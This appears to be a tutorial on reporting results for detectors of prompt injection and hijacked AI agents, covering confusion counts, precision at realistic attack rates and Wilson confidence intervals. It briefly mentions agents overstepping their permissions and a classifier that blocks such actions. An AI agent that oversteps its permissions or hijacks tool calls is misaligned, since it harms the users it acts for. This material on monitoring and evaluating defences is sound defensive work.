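# Reporting a detector's results: confusion counts, Wilson intervals, and precision at a realistic attack rate

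## What do recall, precision and false positive rate measure?

In AI security, a detector is a program that reads an AI system's inputs or outputs and flags those that look like attacks. One common attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a language model will read, such as a web page or an e-mail, hoping that the model will obey them. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model does something its developer trained it to refuse. Many models now run as agents, which act through tools such as a mail client or a file system, and a successful injection can make an agent work for the attacker. Developers test a detector on labelled examples and usually summarize the results as a few percentages, including recall, precision and the false positive rate.

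Programs of this kind are already part of widely sold products. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new Claude Code sessions on several plans have sent tool calls through a classifier since August 14. The classifier blocks dangerous actions, whether they are caused by an attacker or by the model overreaching. Anyone who relies on such a program needs to know how many attacks it misses and how often it raises a false alarm.

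### From a score to a flag

Most detectors give each item a score, and the operator sets a threshold that turns the score into a yes or no. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026), the detector flags a session when the session's score is at or above the threshold. *Prompt Injection Detection*, OpenAI's documentation for a commercial guardrail, gives an example in which a user asks for the weather in Tokyo and the agent calls a weather function. The detector's confidence that something is wrong is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.7, so it does not flag the call. With a threshold of 0.05, it would have flagged the same call.

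*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) distinguishes a detector's ranking, which is whether attacks tend to score higher than benign items, from its decisions to allow or block, which also depend on the threshold. A detector can rank items almost perfectly and still make bad decisions. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), a detector with a fixed threshold of 0.5 caught nearly every attack at every document length, but its false alarms rose as the documents grew longer, even though its ranking barely worsened.

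Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other, so a recall figure is incomplete without its threshold. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give an example using data on 2,162 men whose doctors had measured a blood marker for prostate cancer, adjusted for the size of the gland. With the cutoff at 0.08, the test flagged 98% of the men who had a clinically significant cancer and 84% of the men without one. Raising the cutoff to 0.15 reduced the false alarms to 43% of the men without one, but the test then found only 72% of the cancers.

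The results also depend on when the tester chooses the threshold. Abbasi and colleagues fix theirs before they use the test data. For one of its measures, *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) picks the threshold on the same benign items that it then scores. This favours the detectors, because an operator has to choose a threshold in advance. In the test that follows, the threshold is fixed beforehand.

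### What counts as one item

Detectors differ in what they judge. Akinrele and Gowda classify single prompts. *Passing the Test You Trained On* scores tool outputs, which are the text an agent gets back after using a tool. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) scores web pages. OpenAI's guardrail checks both tool calls and their outputs. Abbasi and colleagues score the whole record of a session after it ends.

The choice of what to count as one item can greatly change the false positive rate. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* describes a detector that cuts a document into overlapping or adjoining stretches of text, called windows, and flags the document if it flags any window. Suppose that it wrongly flags 1% of harmless windows. A harmless document of 2,000 words has 402 windows, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^402, or 98%. Reporting a 1% false positive rate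 without saying that it applies to windows would therefore mislead readers about how often the detector flags harmless documents. Two detectors are comparable only if their rates refer to the same kind of item.

The tester also has to decide which class each item belongs to, which is least clear when an attack fails, such as when an agent reads a planted instruction and ignores it. In recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using agents under injection, Abbasi and colleagues count a run as compromised only when the attacker reached the goal, and they score the 4,987 unsuccessful attacks separately. Counting those runs as benign would have made every flagged one a false positive, and counting them as attacks would have made every unflagged one a miss. The tester must also decide how to count unusable answers from the detector. *BrowseSafe++* generally leaves failed, refused and malformed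 responses out of its metrics, so a detector that gave no usable answer on the hardest pages would not lose recall for it.

### One test, four counts

The examples from here on use an invented test. A tester collects 1,000 finished agent sessions. An attacker hijacked the agent in 200 of them, and the other 800 are benign. The detector scores each session once. In the table, "positive" means only that the detector flagged the session.

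| | Attack sessions | Benign sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 184 true positives (TP) | 8 false positives (FP) | 192 |
| **Not flagged** | 16 false negatives (FN) | 792 true negatives (TN) | 808 |
| **Total** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

These four numbers are the confusion counts, and all three measures come from them.

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, TP/(TP + FN). Here it is 184/200 = 0.92. Other fields call it the true positive rate or sensitivity. Some developers report its complement, the false negative rate, which here is 16/200 = 0.08.

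The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign sessions that the detector flags. Here it is FP/(FP + TN) = 8/800 = 0.01. Medical papers usually give specificity instead, which is 1 − FPR, or 0.99 here.

Precision, called positive predictive value in medicine, is the share of flagged sessions that are attacks. Here it is TP/(TP + FP) = 184/192 = 0.958, or about 96%.

People often confuse precision with the false positive rate (FPR). An FPR of 1% means that the detector flags 1% of benign sessions, not that 1% of its alerts are false. In this test, 8 of the 192 alerts are false, which is 4.2%. The FPR counts the same eight sessions but divides them by all benign sessions instead of all flagged ones. The share of false alerts matters to an analyst working through the queue, while the FPR matters to users whose harmless sessions get stopped.

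Accuracy, the share of all sessions that the detector gets right, is 976/1,000, or 97.6%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a detector that never flagged anything would score 80% on the same test. Many papers also give F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.939 here. Anything that makes precision unreliable also makes F1 unreliable.

### Why precision depends on the mix

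Recall uses only the left-hand column of the table, so it would still be 184/200 if the tester threw away all 800 benign sessions. The FPR uses only the benign column, so removing every attack wouldn't change it. Precision uses the top row, which has one count from each column, so it changes when the tester collects more of one class, even if the detector behaves exactly as before.

If the tester had gathered 8,000 benign sessions of the same kind instead of 800, the same detector would flag about 80 of them at an FPR of 1%. Recall would stay at 0.92 and the FPR at 0.01, but precision would drop to 184/264, or about 0.70. With only 200 benign sessions, the detector would flag about 2, and precision would be 184/186, or about 0.99.

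*How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports Anthropic's tests of its classifier on three separate datasets. The FPR was 0.4% on 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic's own staff. The false negative rate was 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to exfiltrate data. If nearly all of the staff calls were benign, the classifier raised about 40 false alarms. Combining those with the 52 real cases, of which it caught about 43, gives a precision of roughly 52%. Combining them with the 1,000 synthetic attempts gives about 96%. Nearly all of that gap comes from the number of dangerous actions in each dataset, and very little comes from the difference in recall. Anthropic reported neither precision figure, which was sensible, because a precision computed this way would mainly reflect the sizes of its datasets.

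Precision depends on the test as well as the mix. In the prostate data of Monaghan and colleagues, 23% of the men had the cancer, close to the 20% in the invented test. Yet precision at the 0.08 cutoff was only 26%, because the test gave false alarms on 84% of the healthy men.

The share of attacks in any set of items is its prevalence. In a test set, this is called the evaluation prevalence, and here it is 200/1,000, or 20%. Whoever builds the set chooses this share, and it varies widely. OpenAI tested its guardrail on 1,000 samples, half of them positive. Among the test sets in *Passing the Test You Trained On* that contain both classes, the injected share ranges from 28% to 67%, calculated from the listed counts, so even a detector with the same recall and FPR on all of them would have a different precision on each. Testers have a good reason to include many attacks, because recall can't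 be measured well on only a few.

The attack rate is the prevalence of attacks in the traffic the detector handles in real use. Testers don't choose it, and often nobody knows it. Abbasi and colleagues expect successful hijacks to be a small share of real sessions and use rates between 1% and 10% in their calculations. When attacks are rarer in use than in the test, precision falls, sometimes drastically. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), one detector's precision drops from 0.893 to 0.070 when the number of benign items per attack rises from 9 to 999.

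### What a 95% confidence interval means

Chance is a second source of doubt about all three figures. The detector's true recall is the share of attacks it would flag in an endless supply of attacks like the 200 in the test. If the true recall is 0.90, the detector would catch 180 out of 200 attacks on average, but it could easily catch 175 or 184 in a given test. The observed 0.92 is an estimate of the true recall, which the tester cannot observe directly.

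A confidence interval gives a range around the estimate. For 184 catches out of 200, a standard method developed by the statistician Edwin B. Wilson gives a 95% interval from 0.87 to 0.95. Roughly, the interval contains the values of true recall for which a result like 184 would be unsurprising. It includes 0.90 but not 0.80, because a detector with a true recall of 0.80 would catch about 160 attacks in 200 and almost never as many as 184.

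The "95%" describes the method. If people compute 95% intervals repeatedly in valid applications, on average 95% of the intervals will contain the true value. Statisticians call that frequency "coverage". Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, take this definition from Jerzy Neyman, who devised these intervals in the 1930s.

The true recall either lies between 0.87 and 0.95 or it does not. Giving a probability that it does requires a prior distribution, which is a further assumption about which values were plausible before the test. Greenland and colleagues list reading the interval as a 95% chance of containing the true value among the common mistakes. The chance that the result of a second, equally precise study would land inside the interval is about 83% under ideal conditions, rather than 95%, because the second result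 also varies by chance. Nor do the data refute a value just outside the interval, since 95% is a convention and the calculation depends on assumptions that may be wrong.

Experts make these mistakes too. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals interpret statistical results. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six statements about a confidence interval, all of them false according to the study's designers. About 2% rejected all six, and experience made almost no difference. Later critics have faulted the questionnaire, so the 2% may be too low, but the other studies in the review also found plenty of confusion.

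For someone choosing a detector, the interval's assumptions matter more than the philosophy behind it. The interval from 0.87 to 0.95 accounts for the chance involved in drawing these 200 attacks rather than another 200 from the same source. It does not account for attackers changing their methods, mislabelled sessions, or traffic in which attacks are much rarer than one in five. An interval around the precision of 0.958 has the same limits, however narrow it is, so a detector reported to have "96% precision" may not achieve that in use.

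## Why should a report give the four counts?

A reader can calculate recall, FPR and precision from the four counts of the invented test (184, 16, 8 and 792). But someone who reads only "92% recall, 1% FPR, 96% precision" can't tell whether the tester used 1,000 sessions or 100,000, and so doesn't know how far to trust those figures.

### The same percentage from different tests

Suppose two vendors each advertise a false positive rate of 1%. One vendor's detector flagged 1 benign session out of 100, and the other's flagged 100 out of 10,000. The 95% Wilson interval, whose formula comes in the next section, runs from 0.2% to 5.4% for the first detector and from 0.8% to 1.2% for the second. On a service with 100,000 benign sessions a day, the first result is compatible with about 180 to 5,400 false alarms a day, and the second with about 820 to 1,210. One more false positive would have doubled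 the first detector's rate to 2%, but would have raised the second's only to 1.01%.

A rate of "0.0%" is even harder to interpret. The detector may have flagged no benign sessions, or it may have flagged 4 in 10,000, which is 0.04% and rounds to 0.0%. On the service with 100,000 benign sessions a day, 0.04% means 40 false alarms a day. Even a true zero could come from 50 sessions or from 10,000, and zero errors in 50 sessions is weak evidence that false alarms are rare. Counts such as "0/50" or "4/10,000" distinguish these cases.

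### What a reader can do with the counts

*Benchmarking Cyberattack Detection in Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure with User Updates* (Chen, Jacob and Zhang, 2026) tests machine-learning models for detecting tampered requests at charging stations. The attacker changes the amount of energy a driver has requested, or the charging times, to shift load on the power grid. The detector has to distinguish these changes from drivers' own revisions. Chen, Jacob and Zhang simulated the attacks but took the benign requests from real charging records. They report all four counts for the model they selected: 1,060 true positives, 445 false negatives, 12 false positives and 240 true negatives.

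The four counts are enough to check the paper's main figures. Recall is 1,060/1,505 = 0.704, the FPR is 12/252 = 0.048, precision is 1,060/1,072 = 0.989 and F1 is 0.823, all of which match the published values. Readers can also compute measures that the paper omits, such as accuracy. The researchers left it out because the classes were unbalanced and false alarms cause problems of their own. That was a good decision, because the detector's accuracy is 1,300/1,757, or 74%, while a model that flagged every request would have scored 86%.

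A reader can use 12/252 to calculate an interval for the FPR, from 2.7% to 8.1%. The counts also show that 86% of the test items were attacks, which explains much of the high precision. With equal numbers of attacks and benign requests, the same recall and FPR would give a precision of 0.937.

Counts also make errors in a report easier to find. Chen and colleagues divide the attacks according to whether the driver had already revised the request. The model caught 1,042 of 1,479 attacks on original requests and 18 of 26 on revised ones. These add up to the overall result of 1,060 of 1,505. Percentages allow only cruder checks. For example, a recall of 94% on 40 attacks must be a mistake, because catching 37 would give 92.5% and catching 38 would give 95%.

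Researchers who want to combine several studies also need the four counts. Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, reviewed models that detect signs of illness in recordings of children's breathing. Where a paper left out the counts, they tried to calculate them from the sample size and the published metrics. They obtained counts for 6 of the 7 studies of wheeze detection, but for only 7 of the 15 studies of abnormal sounds in general. The other nine studies could not be included in the pooled results. Averaging the percentages would have been a poor substitute. One wheeze model detected 30 of 32 cases (94%) and another detected 401 of 451 (89%). A plain average would give both results equal weight, although the second is based on fourteen times as many cases.

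### Recovering the counts from percentages

Sometimes a reader can do what Park and colleagues did. Suppose that a report gives recall (R), precision (P), the number of attacks (A) and the number of benign items (B). Then:

- TP = R × A
- FN = A − TP
- FP = TP × (1 − P)/P
- TN = B − FP

The third line is the definition of precision solved for FP. In the invented test, R = 0.92 and A = 200 give 184 true positives. With P = 0.958, the third line gives 184 × 0.042/0.958 = 8.07, which rounds to 8 because the number of false positives must be whole.

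Without the class sizes, a reader can't recover the four counts from recall and precision. Those two metrics determine the number of false positives per true positive, but not how many benign items the detector left unflagged. Dividing the third line by B gives FPR = R × (1 − P)/P × A/B. A reader who knows only the ratio of attacks to benign items can therefore calculate the FPR, but not its interval, which depends on the number of benign items.

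Rounding also limits whether a reader can recover the counts from a rate. A recall rounded to a whole percentage point identifies the exact number of catches only if the test had no more than about 100 attacks. With one decimal place, the limit is about 1,000. In Anthropic's figures for its Claude Code classifier, a false negative rate of 17% on 52 cases can only mean 9 misses, and 5.7% of 1,000 can only be 57. But a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 calls could mean anywhere from about 35 to 45 false alarms, even if all the calls were benign.

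Rounded precision causes more trouble, especially when it is high, because the number of false positives depends on the small gap between precision and 100%. A precision printed as 99% may be anything from 98.5% to 99.5%, so the gap may be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. For a detector with 18,400 true positives, that means between about 90 and 280 false positives.

Extra metrics can narrow the range of possible counts. For the runner-up among their models, Chen and colleagues give percentages and class sizes but not the four counts. Its FPR of 0.032 on 252 benign requests can only correspond to 8 false positives. Its recall of 0.650 on 1,505 attacks could mean it caught 978 or 979, but 979 would give an F1 of 0.786 and the paper gives 0.785, so it caught 978. Eight other models in the same table have an FPR of 0.000. They must have had no false positives, because a single one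 among 252 requests would appear as 0.004. These calculations work only because the paper gives the class sizes and three decimal places. They would have been unnecessary if it had also given two counts for each model, the true positives and the false positives.

### The precedent in medicine

Medical researchers have dealt with the same problem for decades, since a diagnostic test also sorts cases into positive and negative. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews these tests before companies can sell them. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends reporting fractions beside percentages, such as 490/500 beside 98.0%, along with 95% confidence intervals, the two-by-two table of results, and a full account of how many subjects the researchers planned to test, tested, analysed and left out.

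In the guidance's worked example, 51 of 220 people have the condition. The test finds 44 of them and wrongly flags 1 of the other 169. Sensitivity is 44/51, or 86.3%, with an interval from 74.3% to 93.2%. The FDA calls this a score interval, another name for the Wilson interval. None of these recommendations is binding.

Academic journals have had their own checklist, the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD), since 2003. Under item 23 of the 2015 version, authors should cross-tabulate the test's results against the reference standard, which is the best available way to establish who has the condition. For a test with yes-or-no results, this cross-tabulation is the table of four counts. Under item 16, authors should also explain how they handled missing data.

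Authors often ignore the checklist. According to *STARD 2015*, the statement that introduced the revised list, evaluations of the first version found that papers reported on average only 1.4 more items than before, and the situation remained "far from optimal". The journal *Radiology* made the checklist mandatory in 2016, and its papers then covered somewhat more of the list overall, but only 3 of 27 diagnostic accuracy papers it published in 2019 included the cross-tabulation.

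A version for artificial intelligence, STARD-AI, followed. Its planners argued in *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* (2021) that the 2015 list did not address the problems that AI raises. The finished guideline adds reporting items specific to AI. It was published on 15 September 2025, according to the EQUATOR Network's catalogue entry, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. A review of such checklists, *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* (2026), warns that the extra length may put authors off and that the guideline will help only if researchers, journals and regulators adopt it. The older checklist's record gives reason to doubt that publication alone will change much. All of these documents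 concern medical tests, so they do not bind developers of attack detectors, and evaluations of such detectors often omit the counts.

### What to state with the counts

The four counts are of little use to a reader who doesn't know what the tester counted. *Artificial intelligence for lung cancer classification in cytology specimens* (2026), a pooled analysis of AI models that classify lung cells, extracted the unit of analysis, the threshold or decision rule, and the reference standard along with the four counts. A report on an attack detector needs much the same information.

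A report should first state what unit it counts. Chen and colleagues call their benchmark "session-level", but its 252 benign items are charging requests from 243 sessions, because some drivers revised their requests. A reader who assumed the 12 false positives were out of 243 sessions would use the wrong denominator.

A report should give the threshold along with the rule used to choose it. Chen and colleagues report a threshold of 1.43054, which applies only to their model. Their rule is more informative. They chose the lowest threshold at which the model accepted at least 95% of all benign requests and 90% of drivers' revisions in a separate set of benign data.

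A report should also say how the tester handled duplicates. In the charging records, drivers submitted more than one input in 73 sessions but changed the energy or departure time in only 45 of them. Chen and colleagues did not count the repeated entries as revisions. In a prompt injection test, a detector that recognizes one attack could get fifty true positives from fifty near-copies of it, so readers need to know how many items the tester removed and how the tester defined a duplicate.

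Finally, the detector may fail to answer. It may time out or, if it is a language model, refuse the task or write something that the software can't parse. Suppose that 12 of the 792 true negatives in the invented test were timeouts that the tester scored as "not flagged". If the live system lets a session continue after a timeout, the FPR of 1% is right. If it blocks the session, those 12 are false alarms, and the FPR is 20/800, or 2.5%. Dropping them from the test would give 8/788, which also rounds to 1%, so a reader who saw only the percentage couldn't tell that they were missing.

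The FDA warns that discarding unclear results is likely to bias the estimates. As one option, it suggests calculating the measures twice, once counting the unclear results as positives and once as negatives. That suits a detector whose users may configure it either way. In one monitor's case, 174 refusals raised the FPR from 0.028 to 0.038. A report should therefore give the number of unclear results in each class and say how the tester scored them.

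### Private traffic and crowded tables

A company can publish the counts without revealing how much traffic it handles, because they describe a test set whose size the tester chose. A company that draws 10,000 benign sessions at random from its logs can publish "100/10,000" without revealing whether the logs held a million sessions or a billion. Keeping the sample size secret would also mean withholding the confidence interval, since a reader can estimate the sample size from the rate and its interval.

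The objection is stronger when the tester labels a random sample of all live traffic, because the counts then reveal the attack rate, which a company may not want attackers to know. The company can avoid this by sampling attacks and benign sessions separately, in numbers fixed beforehand, and reporting recall and the FPR as two fractions.

The other complaint is clutter. A paper that compares 22 families of models on twelve kinds of attack, as Chen and colleagues do, can't print a full table for each combination. But every model is tested on the same data, so the class sizes need to appear only once, in the table's heading. Each row then needs only the true positives and the false positives, and the reader can find the other two counts by subtraction. Results for each kind of attack can go in an appendix or a data file. In running text, "184/200 (92%)" is only a few characters longer than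 "92%".

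## How is a Wilson interval computed, and what does it say about zero errors?

The Wilson interval, which Wilson published in 1927, can be computed on a pocket calculator from two counts: the number of events, k, and the number of items in which the event could have happened, n. For the recall of the invented test, k is 184 catches and n is 200 attacks. For the false positive rate, k is 8 false alarms and n is 800 benign sessions.

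### From a test to an interval

Suppose the detector's true recall is 0.85. The share of attacks caught would then vary from one test of 200 attacks to the next, with a standard deviation of √(0.85 × 0.15/200), or 0.0252. The observed share of 0.92 is 0.07 higher than 0.85, a difference of 2.8 standard deviations. With this many attacks, the share roughly follows a normal distribution, and only 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.96 standard deviations from its mean. A significance test at the 5% level therefore rejects a true recall of 0.85. It does not reject 0.90, because the observed share is only 0.9 standard deviations from that value.

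Statisticians call this a score test. The Wilson interval consists of every value of the true proportion p that the score test would not reject:

|k/n − p| ≤ z √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here z is the number of standard deviations allowed, which is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Since p appears on both sides, finding the limits takes some algebra. Squaring both sides, multiplying by n and collecting the terms in p gives

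(n + z²)p² − (2k + z²)p + k²/n ≤ 0

This is a quadratic in p, and the values that satisfy it lie between its two roots. The usual formula for the roots gives an interval with

- centre: (k + z²/2)/(n + z²)
- half-width: z/(n + z²) × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)

For a 95% interval z² is 3.84, so the centre is the proportion the tester would have found with 1.92 extra events and 1.92 extra non-events, which pulls it towards one half. *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions* (Agresti and Coull, 1998) describes the centre as a weighted average of the observed proportion and 1/2, with a weight of n/(n + z²) on the observed proportion. With 200 attacks that weight is 98%, and the centre is 0.912 instead of 0.920. With 10 attacks the weight would be 72%.

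### The invented test

For recall, the centre is 185.92/203.84 = 0.9121. The half-width is 1.96/203.84 × √(14.72 + 0.96) = 0.0381. The interval runs from 0.874 to 0.950.

For the false positive rate, the centre is 9.92/803.84 = 0.0123 and the half-width is 0.0073, so the interval is 0.0051 to 0.0196. On a service with 100,000 benign sessions a day, the eight false alarms in this test are compatible with about 510 to 1,960 false alarms a day.

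Neither interval is symmetric around the observed rate. The interval for the false positive rate extends 0.0049 below the observed 0.01 and 0.0096 above it. This asymmetry is reasonable because the true rate cannot be less than zero but could be twice the observed rate.

The formula also gives an interval of 0.920 to 0.979 for the precision of 184/192, but that interval applies only to traffic in which one session in five is an attack.

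Most introductory textbooks teach a different interval. It takes the observed proportion and adds and subtracts z times an estimated standard deviation:

k/n ± z √((k/n)(1 − k/n)/n)

This is the Wald interval, named after the statistician Abraham Wald, although Laplace was already using it in 1812. It differs from Wilson's only in that it calculates the standard deviation once, from the observed proportion, instead of recalculating it for each candidate value of p. The difference matters a good deal when the observed proportion is near 0 or 1, because the estimated standard deviation is then small and may be much too small.

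For the invented test, the Wald interval is 0.882 to 0.958 for recall and 0.0031 to 0.0169 for the false positive rate. Both intervals are about as wide as the Wilson intervals but are shifted toward a perfect score. For example, the Wald interval for recall includes 0.957, but for a detector with that recall, a result of 184 would be 2.6 standard deviations below average.

The Wald interval is unreliable when there are few errors. If the detector had raised one false alarm in 800 benign sessions, the interval would run from −0.12% to 0.37%, even though a false positive rate can't be negative. With no false alarms, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point 0, which would rule out any false positive rate above zero. But a detector with a true false positive rate of 0.1% would raise no false alarms in 45% of tests with 800 benign sessions.

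### How often the intervals are right

We can calculate the exact coverage of an interval for a proportion by choosing a true value and a sample size, computing the interval for every possible count, and adding up the probabilities of the counts whose intervals contain the true value.

If a detector's true false positive rate is exactly 1% and it is tested on 800 benign sessions, the Wilson interval contains 1% whenever the test yields 3 to 13 false alarms, which happens in 95.3% of tests. The Wald interval contains it only for 5 to 15 false alarms, or 89.4% of tests. When the Wald interval misses the true rate, it is nearly always too low. In 9.8% of tests, the detector raises four or fewer false alarms and the whole interval lies below 1%, which makes the detector look better than it is.

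Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) made many calculations of this kind in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* and found that the Wald interval's coverage is erratic even in large samples. With 100 items, its coverage is 95.2% if the true proportion is 0.106 but only 91.1% if it is 0.107. Coverage also doesn't improve steadily as the sample grows. For a true proportion of 0.005, a respectable false positive rate, it climbs to 94.5% at 591 items and then drops to 79.2% at 592. It recovers to 94.8% at 953 items, then drops to 85.2% at 954.

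The first drop occurs between 591 and 592 sessions. With one false alarm in 591 sessions, the Wald interval ends at 0.5006%, which just includes the true rate of 0.5%. With one in 592, it ends at 0.4997%, which just excludes it. About 15% of such tests produce exactly one false alarm, and all of their intervals stop including the true rate at once. Any interval for a proportion has jumps like this because counts are whole numbers, but the Wilson interval's jumps are smaller except when errors are extremely rare.

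Brown and colleagues show that the usual textbook conditions for using the Wald interval safely are unreliable. One such condition is that the test can be expected to contain at least five events and five non-events. Even in very large samples that meet it, coverage can fall to 87.5% or lower, and requiring ten of each still allows coverage to fall to 92.6% or lower. The false positives of the invented test would meet the requirement of five. They advise against using the Wald interval at all, and none of the statisticians whose comments the journal printed with the article defended it for practical work.

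Agresti and Coull averaged the coverage of several 95% intervals over all true proportions between 0 and 1, giving each proportion the same weight. The table also includes the Clopper-Pearson interval, often called "exact", which the next part explains.

| Items in the test | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.1% | 95.5% | 99.0% |
| 15 | 81.9% | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| 30 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 97.3% |
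| 50 | 90.1% | 95.2% | 96.9% |
| 100 | 92.2% | 95.1% | 96.5% |

The Wilson interval's coverage averages close to 95% even with five items, while the Wald interval's average is still below 95% with 100. An average over all true proportions is less informative about detectors, because a useful detector has a recall near 1 and a false positive rate near 0. Agresti and Coull repeated the calculation with true proportions concentrated around 0.10, and the ranking stayed the same. Many false positive rates are much lower than 0.10, and the Wilson interval has a weakness at such low rates.

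The same problem also affects evaluations of language models. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that researchers who report error bars for these models usually rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), the result that averages of many independent observations are roughly normally distributed. For answers that are either right or wrong, this produces the Wald interval. They drew 100 true accuracies at random, simulated 200 sets of test results for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained it 92.5% of the time, close to the 92.2% that Agresti and Coull had calculated 27 years earlier.

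Bootstrap intervals also fell short. A bootstrap draws new samples at random from the observed results and measures how much the estimate varies, so if those results contain no errors, it also shows no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. They decline to name a sample size above which the Wald interval becomes safe. For detectors, a single number would be misleading because safety depends on how many errors the test contains, and 954 benign sessions can contain very few.

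They also point out in their paper that the Wilson formula is unsuitable for F1, because F1 is not a simple share of the test items. They instead simulate thousands of plausible sets of the four confusion counts and take the middle 95% of the resulting F1 scores.

### Other intervals

Three alternatives appear often enough that readers will meet them in reports on detectors.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact probabilities of the counts instead of a normal approximation. Its lower limit for recall is the true recall at which 184 or more catches would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the true recall at which 184 or fewer would. This guarantees coverage of at least 95% whatever the true recall is. Because counts are whole numbers, actual coverage is usually higher, and the interval is wider than it needs to be.

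The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a prior distribution that slightly favours values near 0 and 1, updates it with the data to get a beta distribution with parameters k + ½ and n − k + ½, and keeps the middle 95% of that distribution. It needs software, but its coverage is close to that of the Wilson interval. By convention, the lower limit is set to 0 when k is 0, and the upper limit to 1 when k equals n.

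The Agresti-Coull interval is a shortcut for teaching. It adds two events and two non-events to the data and then applies the Wald formula. A more exact version, used in the table below, adds 1.92 of each. This gives it the same centre as the Wilson interval, and it is never narrower.

| 95% interval | Recall, 184/200 | FPR, 8/800 | FPR, 0/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 0.874 to 0.950 | 0.0051 to 0.0196 | 0 to 0.0370 |
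| Wald | 0.882 to 0.958 | 0.0031 to 0.0169 | 0 to 0 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.873 to 0.954 | 0.0043 to 0.0196 | 0 to 0.0362 |
| Jeffreys | 0.876 to 0.952 | 0.0047 to 0.0188 | 0 to 0.0247 |
| Agresti-Coull | 0.873 to 0.951 | 0.0047 to 0.0200 | 0 to 0.0444 |

For the recall of the invented test, the choice of interval hardly matters as long as the tester avoids Wald. The differences grow as errors become rarer, and with zero errors in 100 sessions the Agresti-Coull upper limit is almost twice the Jeffreys upper limit. Brown and colleagues consider the Jeffreys limit too low when there are zero errors and propose a modified version that uses the Clopper-Pearson limit.

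They generally recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for samples of 40 or fewer. Above 40, they find that Wilson, Jeffreys and Agresti-Coull perform about equally well, and they recommend Agresti-Coull because it is the easiest to remember and compute. Agresti and Coull, commenting on that article, prefer the Wilson interval for statistical practice and would keep their own for the classroom. Agresti and Coull's preference makes more sense for detectors, because nobody has to compute these intervals by hand any more, and the Agresti-Coull interval is widest relative to Wilson's when errors are rare, which is the usual case.

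Python's SciPy library computes the Wilson interval for recall with `binomtest(184, 200).proportion_ci(method="wilson")`. If the user leaves out the method, SciPy returns the Clopper-Pearson interval, so a report should name the method.

### The case against Wilson

The Wilson interval's coverage is close to 95% on average, but this isn't guaranteed for any particular true error rate. Coverage is lowest when errors are very rare. When a test of n items yields exactly one error, the lower Wilson limit is about 0.18/n. Suppose the true error rate is just below that. If the test has no errors, the interval starts at 0 and includes the true rate, but with one or more errors it starts too high. Coverage is therefore the probability of no errors, which is about 84%. Agresti and Coull find a minimum of 83.8% for 100 items. A larger sample moves this dip to an error rate closer to zero but does not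 remove it.

In a test with 800 benign sessions, the dip in coverage lies at a false positive rate of about 0.022%, or one false alarm in 4,500 sessions. Coverage is below 90% for rates between roughly 0.013% and 0.022%, and again in a narrow band near 0.07%. Such rates make up a tiny part of the range from 0 to 1, which Agresti and Coull put at 0.2% for 100 items. But detector developers aim for rates this low, so a true rate is more likely to fall in the dip than that percentage suggests.

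The dip is tolerable because when the interval fails there, it lies entirely above the true false positive rate, so the detector is better than reported. The upper limit, which matters most to a buyer, still holds. Once the test can be expected to contain at least one error, Brown and colleagues find that the Wilson interval's coverage stays at about 92% or more in large samples, compared with 86% for the Wald interval. They also propose replacing the lower limit for a single error with 0.051/n. For one false alarm in 800 sessions, this lowers the limit from 0.022% to 0.006%.

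Some statisticians object to intervals that reach 95% coverage only on average. In his comment on the article, George Casella writes that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta, also commenting, argue that anyone would rather hire a fortune teller who does better than promised than one who does worse. They recommend newer intervals that guarantee at least 95% coverage but are narrower than Clopper-Pearson. Brown and colleagues reply that these can still be 8% to 10% wider on average than Jeffreys or Wilson intervals. They add that most statistical models describe reality only approximately, so a guarantee of "at least 95%" is usually weaker than it sounds.

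That reply is especially strong for detectors. The Clopper-Pearson guarantee holds if each test session is an independent draw from the traffic the detector will face. Hardly any collection of attacks meets that condition, and the error from assuming it can be far larger than the difference between 95% and 92%.

Clopper-Pearson is still the better choice for someone who must guarantee at least 95% coverage. A regulator may require a guaranteed confidence level, or a contract may let a customer reject the detector if the upper limit exceeds an agreed rate. Wilson's coverage can fall below 95% for some true rates, which could lead to a dispute, and avoiding that is worth a slightly wider interval. Clopper-Pearson also suits anyone who relies on the lower limit for a very rare event, such as a researcher who wants to show that a failure happens at some minimum rate. For most other reports, Wilson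 is the more sensible default.

### What zero errors show

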